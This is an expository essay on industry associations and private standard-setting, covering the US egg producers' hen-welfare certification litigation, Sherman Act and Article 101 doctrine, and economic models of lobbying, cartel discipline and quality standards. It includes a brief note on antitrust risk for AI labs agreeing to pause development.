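# Private Standard-Setting by Industry Consortia: Private Ordering, Cartels and Legal Enforcement

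## What industry associations do and what competition law forbids

A trade association is a non-profit body that firms in one industry, usually competitors, jointly own and use to promote their common interests. Trade associations have existed for about a thousand years and on every continent, according to *Trade associations, lobbying, and endogenous institutions* (Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer, 2015). A standard-setting organisation is a body in which firms agree on technical, quality or safety specifications. A consortium is any joint body of competing firms.

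A meeting of competitors can produce a safety rule or a price agreement, and an outsider who reads the minutes may be unable to tell which. Sometimes one rule works as both. In the early 2000s United Egg Producers, an American trade group, ran a certification programme for the treatment of laying hens. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2015) described the programme, a certified producer had to give each hen more cage space, file monthly reports and accept periodic audits. It could not "backfill", or replace hens that had died. Under a "100% rule", all of its facilities, including those of affiliates outside the association, had to comply before it could sell any eggs as certified.

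Most of these terms can be explained either as protecting hens or as limiting the egg supply. Giving each hen more space improves its welfare but also reduces the number of hens a henhouse can hold. The 100% rule prevents a producer from advertising humane eggs while crowding its other hens, but also from making up the lost volume elsewhere. Egg buyers called the welfare purpose a pretext for cutting supply. Cal-Maine Foods, the largest US producer of fresh eggs, answered that the industry was responding to consumers and retailers who wanted better treatment of hens, and that nobody meant to restrict supply or affect prices.

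### Functions

Associations do roughly six kinds of work:

- Protecting members from predation, whether by thieves or by officials. Grossman (2020), in *The Politics of Order in Informal Markets*, surveyed 1,179 traders in 199 Lagos markets and found that market associations keep up the institutions that support trade in response to active government interference, rather than where government is absent.
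- Deterring cheating. A dealers' club can expel a member who does not pay for goods and tell everyone else why, which may cost him far more than the one sale.
- Sharing information. Many associations collect members' past sales and hand back industry totals, so that a firm can see whether its bad year was everybody's bad year.
- Writing standards, so that one maker's plug fits another maker's socket, or so that a heater does not catch fire.
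- Lobbying. In a joint letter of June 2026, ICI (2026), the association of US investment funds, and other trade groups asked the antitrust agencies to clarify that an association's involvement "raises no additional antitrust concerns". NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, asked the same agencies for clear rules that protect joint research and the sharing of cybersecurity information.
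- Restricting supply. A jury found in 2023 that egg suppliers had exported eggs to reduce the supply at home, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, regards most association work as good for competition or neutral. Its guidance also says that competitors may not disguise price fixing as activities such as setting safety codes, sharing information or standardising contracts. Occasionally, associations try to fix prices without such a disguise. In 1918 the FTC ordered an association of flag manufacturers to stop its concerted efforts to raise the price of American flags. The association then dissolved because, according to the FTC, it had no other purpose.

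Few cases are that clear-cut, partly because an association needs the same powers for its useful functions as for its harmful ones. To deter cheating, it has to collect information about its members, notice who breaks the rules and punish them. It can use the power to expel members against a dealer who undercuts the others' prices as well as one who doesn't pay. Similarly, Grossman argues that in Lagos, the power that lets an association enforce agreements also lets it extort money from its own members.

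### Two traditions

Economists have drawn opposite conclusions about industry associations, and Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer (2014) observe in *Business Associations, Lobbying, and Endogenous Institutions* that the split follows disciplinary lines. Institutional economists start from situations in which courts cannot enforce agreements, or take years to do so. A merchant who buys cotton unseen from a stranger overseas needs assurance of its quality, and the seller needs assurance of payment. If the courts can't provide it in time, traders write and enforce their own rules, which economists call private ordering. *Examining the Role of a Private-Order Institution in Global Trade*, a study of the Liverpool Cotton Brokers' Association in the nineteenth century, belongs to this tradition. So does the model in Prüfer (2016), *Business Associations and Private Ordering*, which shows how joining an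 association can be worthwhile even for firms already connected by social networks.

Industrial economists and public-choice scholars (who apply economic reasoning to politics) start from the members' incentives. Egg producers as a group earn more if all of them produce less, but each one alone is tempted to produce more. An association gives them a place to agree on the cut and a way to detect who ignores it. The result is a cartel, an agreement among competitors to restrict price, output, quality or innovation for their own gain. Members who cannot restrict competition on their own may ask the state to do it, through a tariff or a licensing rule that keeps newcomers out. This is rent-seeking, which means spending effort to capture existing wealth without creating more. US antitrust law offers little protection against it because courts largely leave joint lobbying outside that law.

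If associations only filled gaps left by the courts, one would expect them to fade where courts work well, and they have not. Sceptics, in turn, have to explain why a large association that can overcome free riding well enough to lobby does not form an equally effective cartel, a question Levine, Mattozzi and Modica (2021) raise in *Trade Associations*. In Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer's model, the answer depends on how secure property already is.

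### The minimum of US law

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a company, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Because every contract restrains somebody, a literal reading would outlaw nearly any contract, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. A case therefore depends on whether the firms made an agreement and whether its restraint on trade was unreasonable.

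Section 1 applies only to agreements. If five producers each decide alone to keep fewer hens, none of them has broken it, even if prices rise. But the FTC treats association rules, codes and bylaws that restrict members as joint decisions by competitors, rather than as the choice of a single organisation. On that basis it acted against a music teachers' association whose code of ethics stopped members from soliciting a rival's students, and against an association of legal support professionals that limited the discounts its members could offer to each other's clients.

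Proof of a conspiracy is often indirect. According to the Third Circuit's *In Re: Processed Egg Products* opinion (2021), the plaintiffs in the egg litigation never found a "smoking gun". They offered evidence of a motive, higher prices, and of three means: recommendations to slaughter hens early and hatch fewer chicks, the certification programme, and the exports. The producers offered an innocent or laudable reason for each. The trial judge told the jury that the agreement itself was what mattered, and that a conspiracy to limit supply could exist whether or not it worked.

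Under the per se rule, a few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal whatever their justification, so proof of the agreement is enough to establish a violation. Price fixing is the standard example, and a naked limit on output (one that serves no joint project) is another. The Third Circuit, following the Supreme Court, reasons that courts have long experience with such restraints and can predict with confidence that nearly all would fail a full examination. The rule makes trials cheaper and the law clearer, but it also condemns the occasional harmless agreement.

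Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Under the steps the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendant must then offer a pro-competitive justification, such as a better product or a label that buyers can trust. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. The Supreme Court does not accept the argument that competition is itself dangerous, and rejected it when an association of engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a protection of public safety. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this precedent would weigh against AI companies too.

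A restriction that would be unlawful on its own can also be lawful as an ancillary restraint, if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it. Two firms that open a shared laboratory may agree to keep its results secret, but not to fix the price of products they already sell, because the laboratory does not need a price agreement to operate. In a certification scheme, audits are easy to defend as ancillary, while a rule about what members do outside the scheme, like the egg producers' 100% rule, is harder to justify.

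Competition law has no separate category for exchanges of information. The FTC is much less concerned about older, aggregated figures managed by an independent third party than about current prices or figures that identify a single company. For years a policy statement on health care provided a rough "safety zone" for exchanges in which a third party gathered the data, the figures were more than three months old, and at least five firms contributed, none of them accounting for more than 25% of any statistic. The Justice Department withdrew the statement in February 2023 as "overly permissive", according to Mondaq's *Managing DOJ, FTC Scrutiny of Trade Association Activity for Anticompetitive Overreach*, and both agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. The withdrawals did not make exchanges inside the old zone illegal, but associations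 lost the assurance the statement had given them.

### Three juries on one set of rules

Lawyers strongly contest whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applies, because the choice often decides the case. In 2020 the Third Circuit held that the rule of reason governed the egg certification programme because it was not an express agreement to reduce supply, according to Justia's summary of *In re: Processed Egg Products* (2020). Carstensen (2023), in *The Third Circuit's Scrambling of Precedent in Processed Eggs*, criticises the ruling and says that producers agreed to limit production and that a jury found the agreement existed.

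That jury nonetheless found for the producers, concluding that the alleged conspiracy had not unreasonably restrained supply, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Defense Verdict in Eggs Class Action*, a notice from EI, an economics consultancy whose president testified at the trial. A second jury, in a suit by supermarket chains, found no conspiracy. In *Kraft Foods Global, Inc. v. United Egg Producers, Inc* (2023), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a third jury found the producers and their trade groups liable to four food manufacturers. According to Fortune's account of the court documents, the jury found that the conspiracy's methods included cage space, early slaughter and flock reduction.

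All three trials used the rule of reason. The verdicts do not strictly contradict one another, because the plaintiffs differed and the second jury's verdict form described a single conspiracy made up of all three programmes. Still, the legal test did not settle what the hen-welfare rules were for. Jurors reached different conclusions even though they heard weeks of testimony and could judge the witnesses, and a regulator or customer usually has much less evidence.

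### Who enforces

Anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation can sue in federal court for three times the damage plus a reasonable attorney's fee, under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024). In the Illinois case the jury awarded $17.7 million, which federal law triples to more than $53 million, as Volmert reported for the Associated Press in *Jury orders egg suppliers to pay $17.7 million in damages*. *The Treble Damage Bonanza* lists purposes of such suits that include compensating victims, preventing violations and helping the government find offenders. The suits are also slow. The food companies sued in 2011, and the court was still considering the award in July 2026, according to Perlman (2026) in *Cal-Maine Says DOJ Deal Doesn't Impact Private Case*.

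State attorneys general can sue as well, and Felstead points out that federal enforcement discretion does not bind them, so a sympathetic administration in Washington is only partial protection. In June 2026 the Justice Department and 17 states sued three egg producers over a different scheme, alleging that they had coordinated bids on a spot market to push up a published price benchmark. The government can prosecute price fixing as a crime, but it brought a civil case and proposed settlements the same day. The producers admitted no liability. The National Law Review's *DOJ and States Settle Egg Price-Fixing Allegations With Civil Conduct Remedies* describes terms that include monitoring the meetings of cooperatives and joint ventures.

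### Article 101 in the European Union

The European Union's counterpart to section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It covers agreements between undertakings (businesses) and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Unlike the Sherman Act, it also explicitly names "decisions by associations of undertakings", so firms cannot escape the ban by acting through a common body. The ban applies to coordination that has the object or effect of restricting competition. The article's examples include limits on production, investment and technical development, the last of which is relevant to any industry whose members might agree to hold a technology back.

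Prohibited agreements are automatically void, but the third paragraph of the article allows an exemption if four conditions are met. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit; the restrictions must be indispensable; and competition must remain in a substantial part of the market. This weighing resembles the rule of reason, though European law sets out the conditions in writing.

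### Three kinds of legal enforcement

"Strong law" can mean three different things for a consortium. Protection of property and contract means the courts, police and honest officials who let a firm keep what it earns and hold its customers to their promises. Economists use "security of property rights" to mean the share of its earnings that a firm can expect not to lose to theft, fraud and predatory officials. Antitrust enforcement means the likelihood that an agency, a state or a private plaintiff catches competitors who restrict trade, and the penalty that follows. Public safety regulation means binding rules about the product, such as a statute on the size of hen cages.

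A country can have dependable courts and a severe antitrust law but few public rules on a particular subject, as the United States did when its egg producers wrote their cage standards. According to Cal-Maine, many state laws are now based on those standards. This affects liability, because producers who merely obey a statute have not conspired with anyone. A more active state does not always make property safer, because officials can themselves be a threat. The Lagos associations built order as a defence against them.

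Companies that train the most capable AI models compete with one another but share safety practices through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. In 2026 one of them, Anthropic, wrote that it would expect to slow or pause development if its rivals verifiably did the same. Felstead warns that a court could treat a formal agreement to slow or pause as an output restriction, which is illegal per se.

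## Two models of when a trade association helps or harms the economy

Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer model a trade association that can lobby either for honest courts, which also help firms that never paid it a fee, or for a subsidy, which takes money from others. Its choice depends mostly on how secure property already is. The model leaves out price fixing, so it cannot explain when an association becomes a cartel. Levine and colleagues take up that question.

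### How the lobbying model works

The equations below follow a preliminary draft of May 2014, and the published article may differ from it in detail.

An economy contains n firms, whose sizes, ρ, are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so five firms would have sizes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each firm chooses how much effort e to put into finding buyers, at a cost of αe²/2, where α is a constant. Its operating profit is e(1 + ρ)γ, where γ is the security of property rights, measured as the share of profit a firm keeps. The share it loses, 1 − γ, disappears from the economy, so the model excludes any gains to thieves. The state taxes operating profit at a rate τ and spends the revenue on public goods, which benefit each firm in proportion to its size.

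The association can spend money on two kinds of lobbying. For a fixed sum s it can press the ruler for better property rights, which raises γ for every firm, member or not, to

γ' = 1 − σ(1 − γ).

The campaign multiplies the share that firms lose by σ, a number between 0 and 1. At σ = 0 it ends all losses, and at σ = 1 it changes nothing. The association can instead spend another fixed sum, r, to persuade the ruler to hand it all the tax revenue. Members then divide the revenue by size, while outsiders lose their public goods. This is how the model represents rent-seeking. Running the association also has a fixed administrative cost, k.

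The moves come in this order:

1. Each firm decides whether to join.
2. Members vote on lobbying for better property rights.
3. Every firm chooses its effort.
4. Members vote on lobbying for the tax revenue.

Firms can foresee all of this, so the solution starts from the last vote and works back to the decision to join.

### Who joins

When a trade association captures the tax revenue, its members gain only what outsiders would otherwise have received. In the five-firm economy, the three largest firms already receive 90% of the benefit of public spending, so an association of those three would gain only the remaining 10%. The two largest would gain 30%, and the largest alone would gain 60%. A small association of big firms therefore has the strongest reason to seek rents.

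The reverse is true of property rights. Everyone benefits from a campaign but only members pay for it, so it becomes worth its cost to them when enough of the beneficiaries have joined. Suppose firms keep 20% of their profit, σ is 0.5, the tax rate is 20% and α is 1. A campaign is then worth 0.72 to the two largest firms together and 0.95 to the three largest. If it costs 0.8, including administration, it needs three members. The third firm joins because it knows there will be no campaign otherwise. The two smallest firms stay out but still benefit from the better courts.

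Free riding therefore stops when the next firm's departure would end the campaign. This seems plausible for five firms but less so for five thousand, since each would have to believe that the campaign depended on its own fee. The model also assumes that fees rise with firm size and match what members gain. Given such fees and full information, an association forms whenever a rights campaign is worth its cost to the economy as a whole. This result is much more optimistic than most work on collective action suggests.

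The rent-seeking equilibrium depends on the draft's assumption that administrative costs, and therefore fees, are high enough to keep out firms just below the cut-off. Otherwise, such a firm would want to join and vote against the capture, since one more member makes the capture unprofitable. By the same logic, an association that had to admit any firm for a low fee would find it harder to live off public money.

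### A worked example

A firm raises its effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in after tax, so αe = (1 + ρ)γ(1 − τ), and effort is proportional to γ. (This ignores the part of a firm's own tax that returns to it as public goods, which is small when there are many firms.) Profit is proportional to effort times γ, and therefore to γ². If the share firms keep doubles, total profit quadruples, because firms also double their effort.

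It follows that the gain from better rights is proportional to γ'² − γ², and the revenue open to capture to γ². With σ = 0.5 the numbers are:

| Share kept, γ | Share kept after a rights campaign, γ' | Gain from better rights | Revenue open to capture before the campaign | Revenue open to capture after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
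| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The gain from better rights and the revenue worth capturing are multiplied by different constants, which depend on the tax rate, so one can compare gains with one another but not with revenues. As γ rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the gain falls by about 70% and the revenue grows twentyfold.

The gains at 0.2 and 0.5 are almost equal because the incentive is greatest at an intermediate level of security, not where property is least safe. The gain equals (γ' − γ)(γ' + γ). The first factor is the improvement in security, which is largest when γ is zero. The second factor rises with γ, because each point of security is worth more when firms already keep a fair amount of their profit and produce accordingly. The derivative of the product is zero at γ = σ/(1 + σ), where the gain peaks. In this example, the peak is at one third, with a gain of 0.33. At γ = 0 the gain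 is only 0.25, the same as in an economy where firms already keep two thirds of their profit.

In the published abstract, Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer write that incentives to lobby for rights are "highest when property rights are unprotected". In the set-up used here, these incentives are higher in badly protected economies than in well protected ones, but they are highest at zero security only if σ is zero. The peak always lies between no security and one half. Firms that keep practically nothing have less reason to organise than firms with weak protection, because they have so little business to protect.

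The two kinds of lobbying reinforce each other. Better property rights lead firms to produce more, which raises the tax revenue available to capture. At γ = 0.5, a successful campaign for better rights more than doubles that revenue. Members who expect to capture the revenue also have an extra reason to lobby for secure property. Even a business elite that had thoroughly corrupted its government would first want outsiders to feel safe enough to earn taxable income.

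This produces three ranges of γ:

- When property is insecure, the association lobbies only for better rights. There is little revenue to capture, and a membership broad enough to pay for the campaign would gain little from capturing it.
- In a middle range it does both.
- When property is secure, another campaign for rights no longer pays for itself, and the association only seeks rents.

The boundaries between the ranges depend on the costs s, r and k, on σ, and on the tax rate. The values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 are illustrations, not boundaries. Rent-seeking is most tempting at tax rates near 50%, because a low rate collects little revenue and a high one discourages effort (revenue depends on τ(1 − τ)).

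The game runs only once, so applying it to repeated campaigns is an extrapolation, not a result of the model. With σ = 0.5, three successful campaigns would raise an economy's γ from 0.2 to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. An association that began by campaigning for honest courts could end up relying on subsidies because those campaigns succeeded, even if its members' motives never changed. This suggests that an association's good record is weak evidence about what it will do next.

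### Who gains and who loses

Members always gain in this model, since they are free to leave. Outsiders gain when the association lobbies only for rights and lose when it only seeks rents. When it does both, the smallest outsiders gain, because their property is safer and they never got much from public goods. Medium-sized outsiders can lose more in public goods than they gain in security.

That last result depends on the assumption that public goods help large firms most. If a road or a port is worth the same to every firm, the smallest firms fare worst in the draft's model.

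The model probably also understates the economic harm of rent-seeking. In the model, diverted revenue is only a transfer, so the total loss is what the association spends on lobbying and administration. But public goods can be worth much more than the taxes that pay for them, in which case losing a court system to fund a subsidy would do far more economic harm than the spending on lobbying.

### Why a strong lobby can be a weak cartel

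The United States has more than two million farms, which together produce slightly more than 1% of national income and receive subsidies worth about half a per cent of it. Each farmer would rather leave the cost of lobbying to the others, yet farmers still lobby successfully. Farmers would also earn more if they all planted less, but each would rather leave the cutting back to the others. Levine and colleagues try to explain why groups overcome this free-riding so much more often when lobbying than when restricting output.

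In this model, a group sets a target for every member and a penalty P for missing it. Monitoring is imperfect, so an honest member looks guilty with probability π, and a cheat with the higher probability Π. To deter cheating, (Π − π)P must be at least what a cheat gains. But the group also punishes some honest members by mistake, so each honest member loses πP on average. With the smallest penalty that deters cheating, this loss is θ times the gain from cheating, where θ = π/(Π − π) measures how difficult monitoring is. If honest members look guilty 5% of the time and cheats 55% of the time, θ is 0.1.

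When a group lobbies, a member who cheats can gain at most the contribution he withholds. At θ = 0.1, disciplining members therefore adds 10% to the cost of lobbying, and the group still lobbies if the prize is worth the total cost.

A cartel member has a better option than ignoring the cut. The cartel has pushed the price above cost, so he can expand far beyond what he produced before, and as one of thousands he need not worry about depressing the price. The only thing that holds him back is his own rising cost. Levine and colleagues let each extra unit cost 1 up to a firm's normal capacity, also set at 1, and 1 + b(x − 1) at any higher output x. The slope b is high where expansion is difficult. (They write it as σ, but it has nothing to do with the σ of the lobbying model.)

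Suppose, for illustration, that the price is 6 − 5x, where x is now average output per firm. Under competition each firm produces 1 unit, the price is 1 and nobody makes a profit. A quota of 0.8 raises the price to 2 and gives each honest firm a profit of 0.8. A cheat expands until his marginal cost is also 2, which happens at an output of 1 + 1/b, and he earns 0.2 + 1/(2b) more than an honest member. With θ = 0.1:

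| Slope of cost beyond capacity, b | Cheat's output | Gain from cheating | Cost of discipline per firm | Profit left per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 10.2 | 1.02 | −0.22 |

When expansion is very cheap, the quota leaves members worse off than open competition would. They could try a smaller cut, but as b approaches zero, their best possible outcome approaches the competitive one. According to a remark in the accepted manuscript, the required penalty increases with the slope, but this contradicts the formula in the same passage. The argument depends on the penalty falling as the slope rises, as it does here.

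A larger potential gain also makes lobbying easier to sustain but a cartel harder to sustain. Doubling the value of the market roughly doubles a cartel's profit from restricting output, but it quadruples the gain from cheating, because a member who cheats sells more extra units and earns a higher margin on each.

This explanation applies to large groups. In a group of thousands, random variation hides one firm's cheating, so a threat to punish the whole group does not deter it. When there are only a handful of firms, one that floods the market lowers its own price, which limits what it can gain. The others are also likely to notice and can start a price war. Levine and colleagues find that the cost of expansion matters much less in small cartels, and that with good monitoring such cartels can get close to the monopoly outcome whatever that cost is. Their explanation of why cartels fail therefore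 gives no reason to expect a cartel of five firms to fail.

#### Fines

If a cheat pays a fine to the other members, his loss is their gain, so punishing him does much less harm to the group as a whole. But fines give the members who collect them a reason to make false accusations, and the group still needs a harsher sanction for a member who refuses to pay. Exclusion and fines are both common. In one sample of cartels that Levine and colleagues cite, 27% excluded members and 15% fined them.

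Their example is the Consorzio Grana Padano, an Italian association of about 200 cheese producers that owns the Grana Padano trademark. It had inspectors on the producers' premises, and a producer who lost the trademark could no longer have used the name. In 2004 the Italian competition authority penalised it, essentially for fining members who made too much cheese. Two hundred producers would normally be a lot for a cartel, but the quality scheme had already paid for the monitoring. Levine and colleagues conclude that authorities should ban such fines, which are easy to observe. This seems right, though the consortium fined its members openly because it thought the system was legal, and a group that knew such fines were banned might hide them.

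#### The evidence for this explanation

Levine and colleagues compare three occupations. Manufacturers can observe one another but can also expand easily, so they should be good at lobbying but bad at forming cartels. Factory workers can also observe one another, but they have limited hours to sell, so they should be good at both. Labour unions do lobby and restrict the supply of work. Hairdressers also have limited hours, but they work in scattered shops where they can't observe one another, so they should be bad at both.

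American union membership roughly fits this prediction. In 2017–2018, unions covered 6.6% of workers in personal care and service, compared with 20.2% in construction and extraction and 37.2% in education, training and libraries. This is a loose test, because these occupations differ in employers and labour law as well as in how easily colleagues can watch each other. Historical evidence is perhaps better. Unions restricted the supply of labour even where governments were hostile to them, as in the United States in the early twentieth century and in communist Poland, so legal support cannot fully explain their ability to do so.

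Large cartels may instead be rare because they are illegal, while lobbying is not. Levine and colleagues have two replies. One draws on a study of German cartels between 1958 and 2004, in which the median legal cartel had four members and the median illegal one had five. If illegality kept cartels small, the legal ones should have been larger. This supports their case, but the German cartel office chose which cartels to authorise, and the illegal ones in the study are only those that were discovered.

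Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that firms could restrict output indirectly, for instance by agreeing on a six-hour shift out of concern for workers, and that this would probably not break antitrust law. Indirect restrictions are harder to condemn than a price agreement, but they still carry considerable legal risk. The egg producers' limit on hens per cage was similar, and one of the three juries found against the producers.

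### Broad and narrow groups

Both models respond to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups struggle to organise because each member would rather let the others contribute. According to Molnár's literature review *What Do Business Associations Do?* (2020), Olson's remedy for large groups was typically a "selective incentive", a benefit that only those who take part receive, such as insurance for members. In the cartel model, penalties serve the same purpose by punishing members who don't cooperate. In the lobbying model, members contribute only because each believes the campaign would collapse without him, which is probably the model's weakest assumption when applied to a large industry.

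Olson's later book, *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), distinguishes broad from narrow groups. As Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer's draft summarises it, a broad association represents much of the economy and so tends to favour reforms that benefit everyone, but it is often too weak to secure them because its members want such different things. A narrow association has few, similar members, who can more easily coordinate and win favours for themselves.

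Each kind of group has the same incentives in the lobbying model as in Olson's. In the five-firm example, a group that already receives 90% of public spending has little left to take from others, while a group that receives 40% has a lot. The models differ on whether broad groups can act. Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer argue that they can where property is insecure, because the threat of theft or extortion gives otherwise very different firms a common interest. Olson's pessimism would then apply mainly to richer countries, where that threat has faded and members' other interests divide them.

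A "broad" group can mean one with many members or one whose members make up a large share of the economy. American farmers number in the millions but produce only about 1% of national income. By Olson's later standard they are a narrow group, and they lobby like one, for subsidies that others pay for. They count against only his earlier claim that large numbers make organising difficult. The two meanings cannot be separated in the lobbying model, because adding members there always increases the share of the economy inside the association.

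The model also assumes that the firms with the most to gain will lobby together. *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi's study of lobbying over American trade policy, found that firms lobby through associations more often in competitive industries. In a concentrated industry, a firm that wins a tariff on its own product can raise its price and keep the gain, so it has more reason to lobby alone. In a competitive industry, raising prices is more likely to reduce a firm's profits, so firms lobby together for tariffs on everything the sector makes. If this pattern holds more generally, the small club of big firms that the lobbying model predicts for well-governed countries may often not be an association, and counting associations would miss much of the rent-seeking.

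### How far the assumptions hold

#### Security as a single number

The lobbying model represents security by a single number, γ, that is the same for every firm. In practice, γ combines at least two things, protection by the state and protection from it. A government can have courts that enforce contracts and tax inspectors who demand bribes, or the reverse. An association facing theft would want a stronger police force, while one facing extortion by officials, as in Lagos, would want a weaker one. The model implies that both have a reason to lobby for more security, but it doesn't predict what they would lobby for or whether the ruler would see it as a threat.

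A more serious problem is that the model assumes better rights benefit everyone. Associations can also protect only their own members, and according to the draft, the first merchant guilds mainly defended their members' property against non-members. Molnár points out that selective enforcement of property rights or contracts creates a barrier to entry for outsiders. Exclusive protection would solve the free-rider problem, since firms would have to join to get it, but it would also remove the benefit to outsiders on which the favourable result for badly governed countries depends. Before concluding that an association in such a country does good, one would want to know whether non-members can use the courts or the safer road.

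Factors other than security could also keep an association honest. Molnár rejects the division into good, market-supporting work and bad lobbying, and argues that any function of an association can create wealth or merely redistribute it. Giving information to a ministry may produce a better rule or a favour. Agreeing on contract terms can save everyone's time or make collusion easier. He suggests that the outcome depends partly on competition in the members' own markets, members' control over the association's officials, rivalry between associations, accountable politicians and the state's ability to monitor. Molnár describes the evidence on these factors as scarce. Still, they might explain why two associations in the same country, with the same courts, can behave quite differently, which a single γ cannot explain.

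#### No consumers

The lobbying model has no customers, so an association in it cannot raise prices. A firm's profit depends on its effort, size and security, and the association can do harm only by taking tax revenue. Leaving out prices may not matter much where property is insecure and theft is the main danger, but an association there could also fix prices while it campaigned for better courts, and customers might lose more than they gained. The welfare result for economies with poorly protected property is therefore an upper bound on the association's benefit to the economy. Adding the cartel model narrows the danger of price fixing to industries with few firms, firms that cannot expand cheaply, or an association that can monitor and fine its members at low cost.

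Both models also omit group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, because a boycott can hurt a supplier or a newcomer without any quota on members' output or any public money. Yun (2026), in *Trade Associations, Group Boycotts, and the Collective Use of Market Power*, counts boycotts among the harms that can follow when an association represents the shared interests of rivals, and sets these harms against benefits such as expertise, standards and certification.

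#### No antitrust authority

In their draft, Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer suggest that their results explain why countries with secure property rights also have developed competition law: these countries needed a way to restrain associations that had turned to rent-seeking. That may well be what happened, but it does not follow from the model. The harm in the model comes from lobbying the state for money, which American antitrust law largely leaves alone. Rules on lobbying, subsidies and public spending would be the more direct remedy.

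An authority fits more naturally into the cartel model, where it could penalize a quota. In the example with b = 1, a quota leaves each firm 0.73 better off than competition would, so an expected penalty above that amount would deter it. The authority could also make cheating harder to detect, for example by stopping the exchange of figures that identify individual firms. If honest members then looked guilty 30% of the time instead of 5%, θ would rise from 0.1 to 1.2 and discipline would cost each firm 0.84, more than the 0.8 that the quota brings in. The same change could make it harder to collect contributions to a lobby or enforce a safety rule, if the association relied on the same information.

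Both versions assume that the authority wants to protect competition. Benson, Greenhut and Holcombe (1987) quote a 1969 claim by Richard Posner, later a prominent federal judge, that Federal Trade Commission investigations were seldom in the public interest and that companies, trade associations and unions were behind them. The claim is old and concerns only one agency, but it suggests that an authority added to either model should be open to lobbying, like the ruler already in one of them, since an association could gain as much from an investigation of its members' rivals as from a subsidy.

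## Models of how private standards are set and enforced

Unlike the lobbying and cartel models, models of private standards allow product quality to vary, so they can explain a minimum cage size or a fire-safety rule. They begin with customers, who often cannot judge quality for themselves. The outcome then depends on who sets the standard, who enforces it, and who owns the technology it requires.

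### Who chooses the level

A buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only the price of an average one. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains how this can ruin a market. Owners of good cars keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse and the price falls again. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, shows that this deterioration is a general problem in markets where sellers know more than buyers, then examines whether a minimum standard would help and what happens when sellers set it themselves.

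A small example with invented numbers shows both effects. A trade has ten low-grade, ten medium-grade and ten high-grade sellers, and each can do one job. The keenest buyer would pay 20 for a low-grade job, 60 for a medium-grade one and 100 for a high-grade one. The sellers could earn 5, 35 and 55 respectively in other work. Buyers know the average grade but can't tell the sellers apart, so every seller gets the same price. That price is the keenest buyer's average value for the sellers in the market, minus 1 for each of those sellers, because additional sellers must sell to less eager buyers.

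With all thirty sellers at work, the average value is 60 and the price is 30. The high-grade sellers leave for better-paid work, which lowers the price to 20. The medium-grade sellers then leave too, and the price drops to 10. A rule that bans low-grade work brings the high-grade and medium-grade sellers back.

| Lowest grade allowed | Sellers at work | Price | Sellers' gain | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
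|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (no standard) | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Medium | 20 | 60 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| High | 10 | 90 | 350 | 50 | 400 |

The medium minimum is best overall, but sellers as a group earn more from the high one, because it removes ten competitors and raises the price for those who remain. If the high-grade sellers run the association, they have a much stronger incentive to choose the high minimum, since each of them gains 35 instead of 5. This illustrates Leland's conclusion that a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

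The temptation depends on how much a smaller supply raises the price. If each additional seller lowered the price by only 0.5, the sellers would earn 500 under the medium minimum and 400 under the high one, so they would choose the medium minimum, which is the better standard, without supervision. The temptation also depends on each seller being able to do only one job. If the high-grade sellers could expand cheaply, shutting out the others would raise the price much less.

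According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland found that a professional group will usually set its quality standard either too high or too low. It can be too low because the price depends on the least eager buyer. If that buyer cares little about quality while the others care a great deal, the group has little reason to provide it.

Other economists doubt that a minimum standard helps. The market in the example unravels because better sellers have better alternatives. Metzger, in a working paper for the FTC, finds that if suppliers' opportunity costs instead fall as quality rises, quality is not generally too low and licensing is not always desirable. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* goes further and argues that a minimum standard lowers overall welfare by reducing the supply of skill. Berk, a co-author, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that prices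 already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, and that forcing them out reduces competition and raises prices. Much of this disagreement is about whether removing bad sellers brings good ones back, since a ban is much less useful where the good ones never left.

Certification avoids some of the harm of a ban because low-grade sellers can keep selling, without the label, to buyers who would rather pay less. According to Healthcare Economist, Leland accepts that certification would probably be better than licensing. The egg producers' programme was a certification scheme in form, but the 100% rule removed part of this advantage because a producer could not sell certified eggs to one supermarket and cheaper, uncertified ones to another.

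### Who polices the members

A quality label tells buyers little unless someone checks that sellers meet the standard. *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) studies goods whose quality buyers discover only by using them. Sellers of such goods may want to set and enforce standards, but they have less incentive to do so when monitoring is expensive or their organisation has many members.

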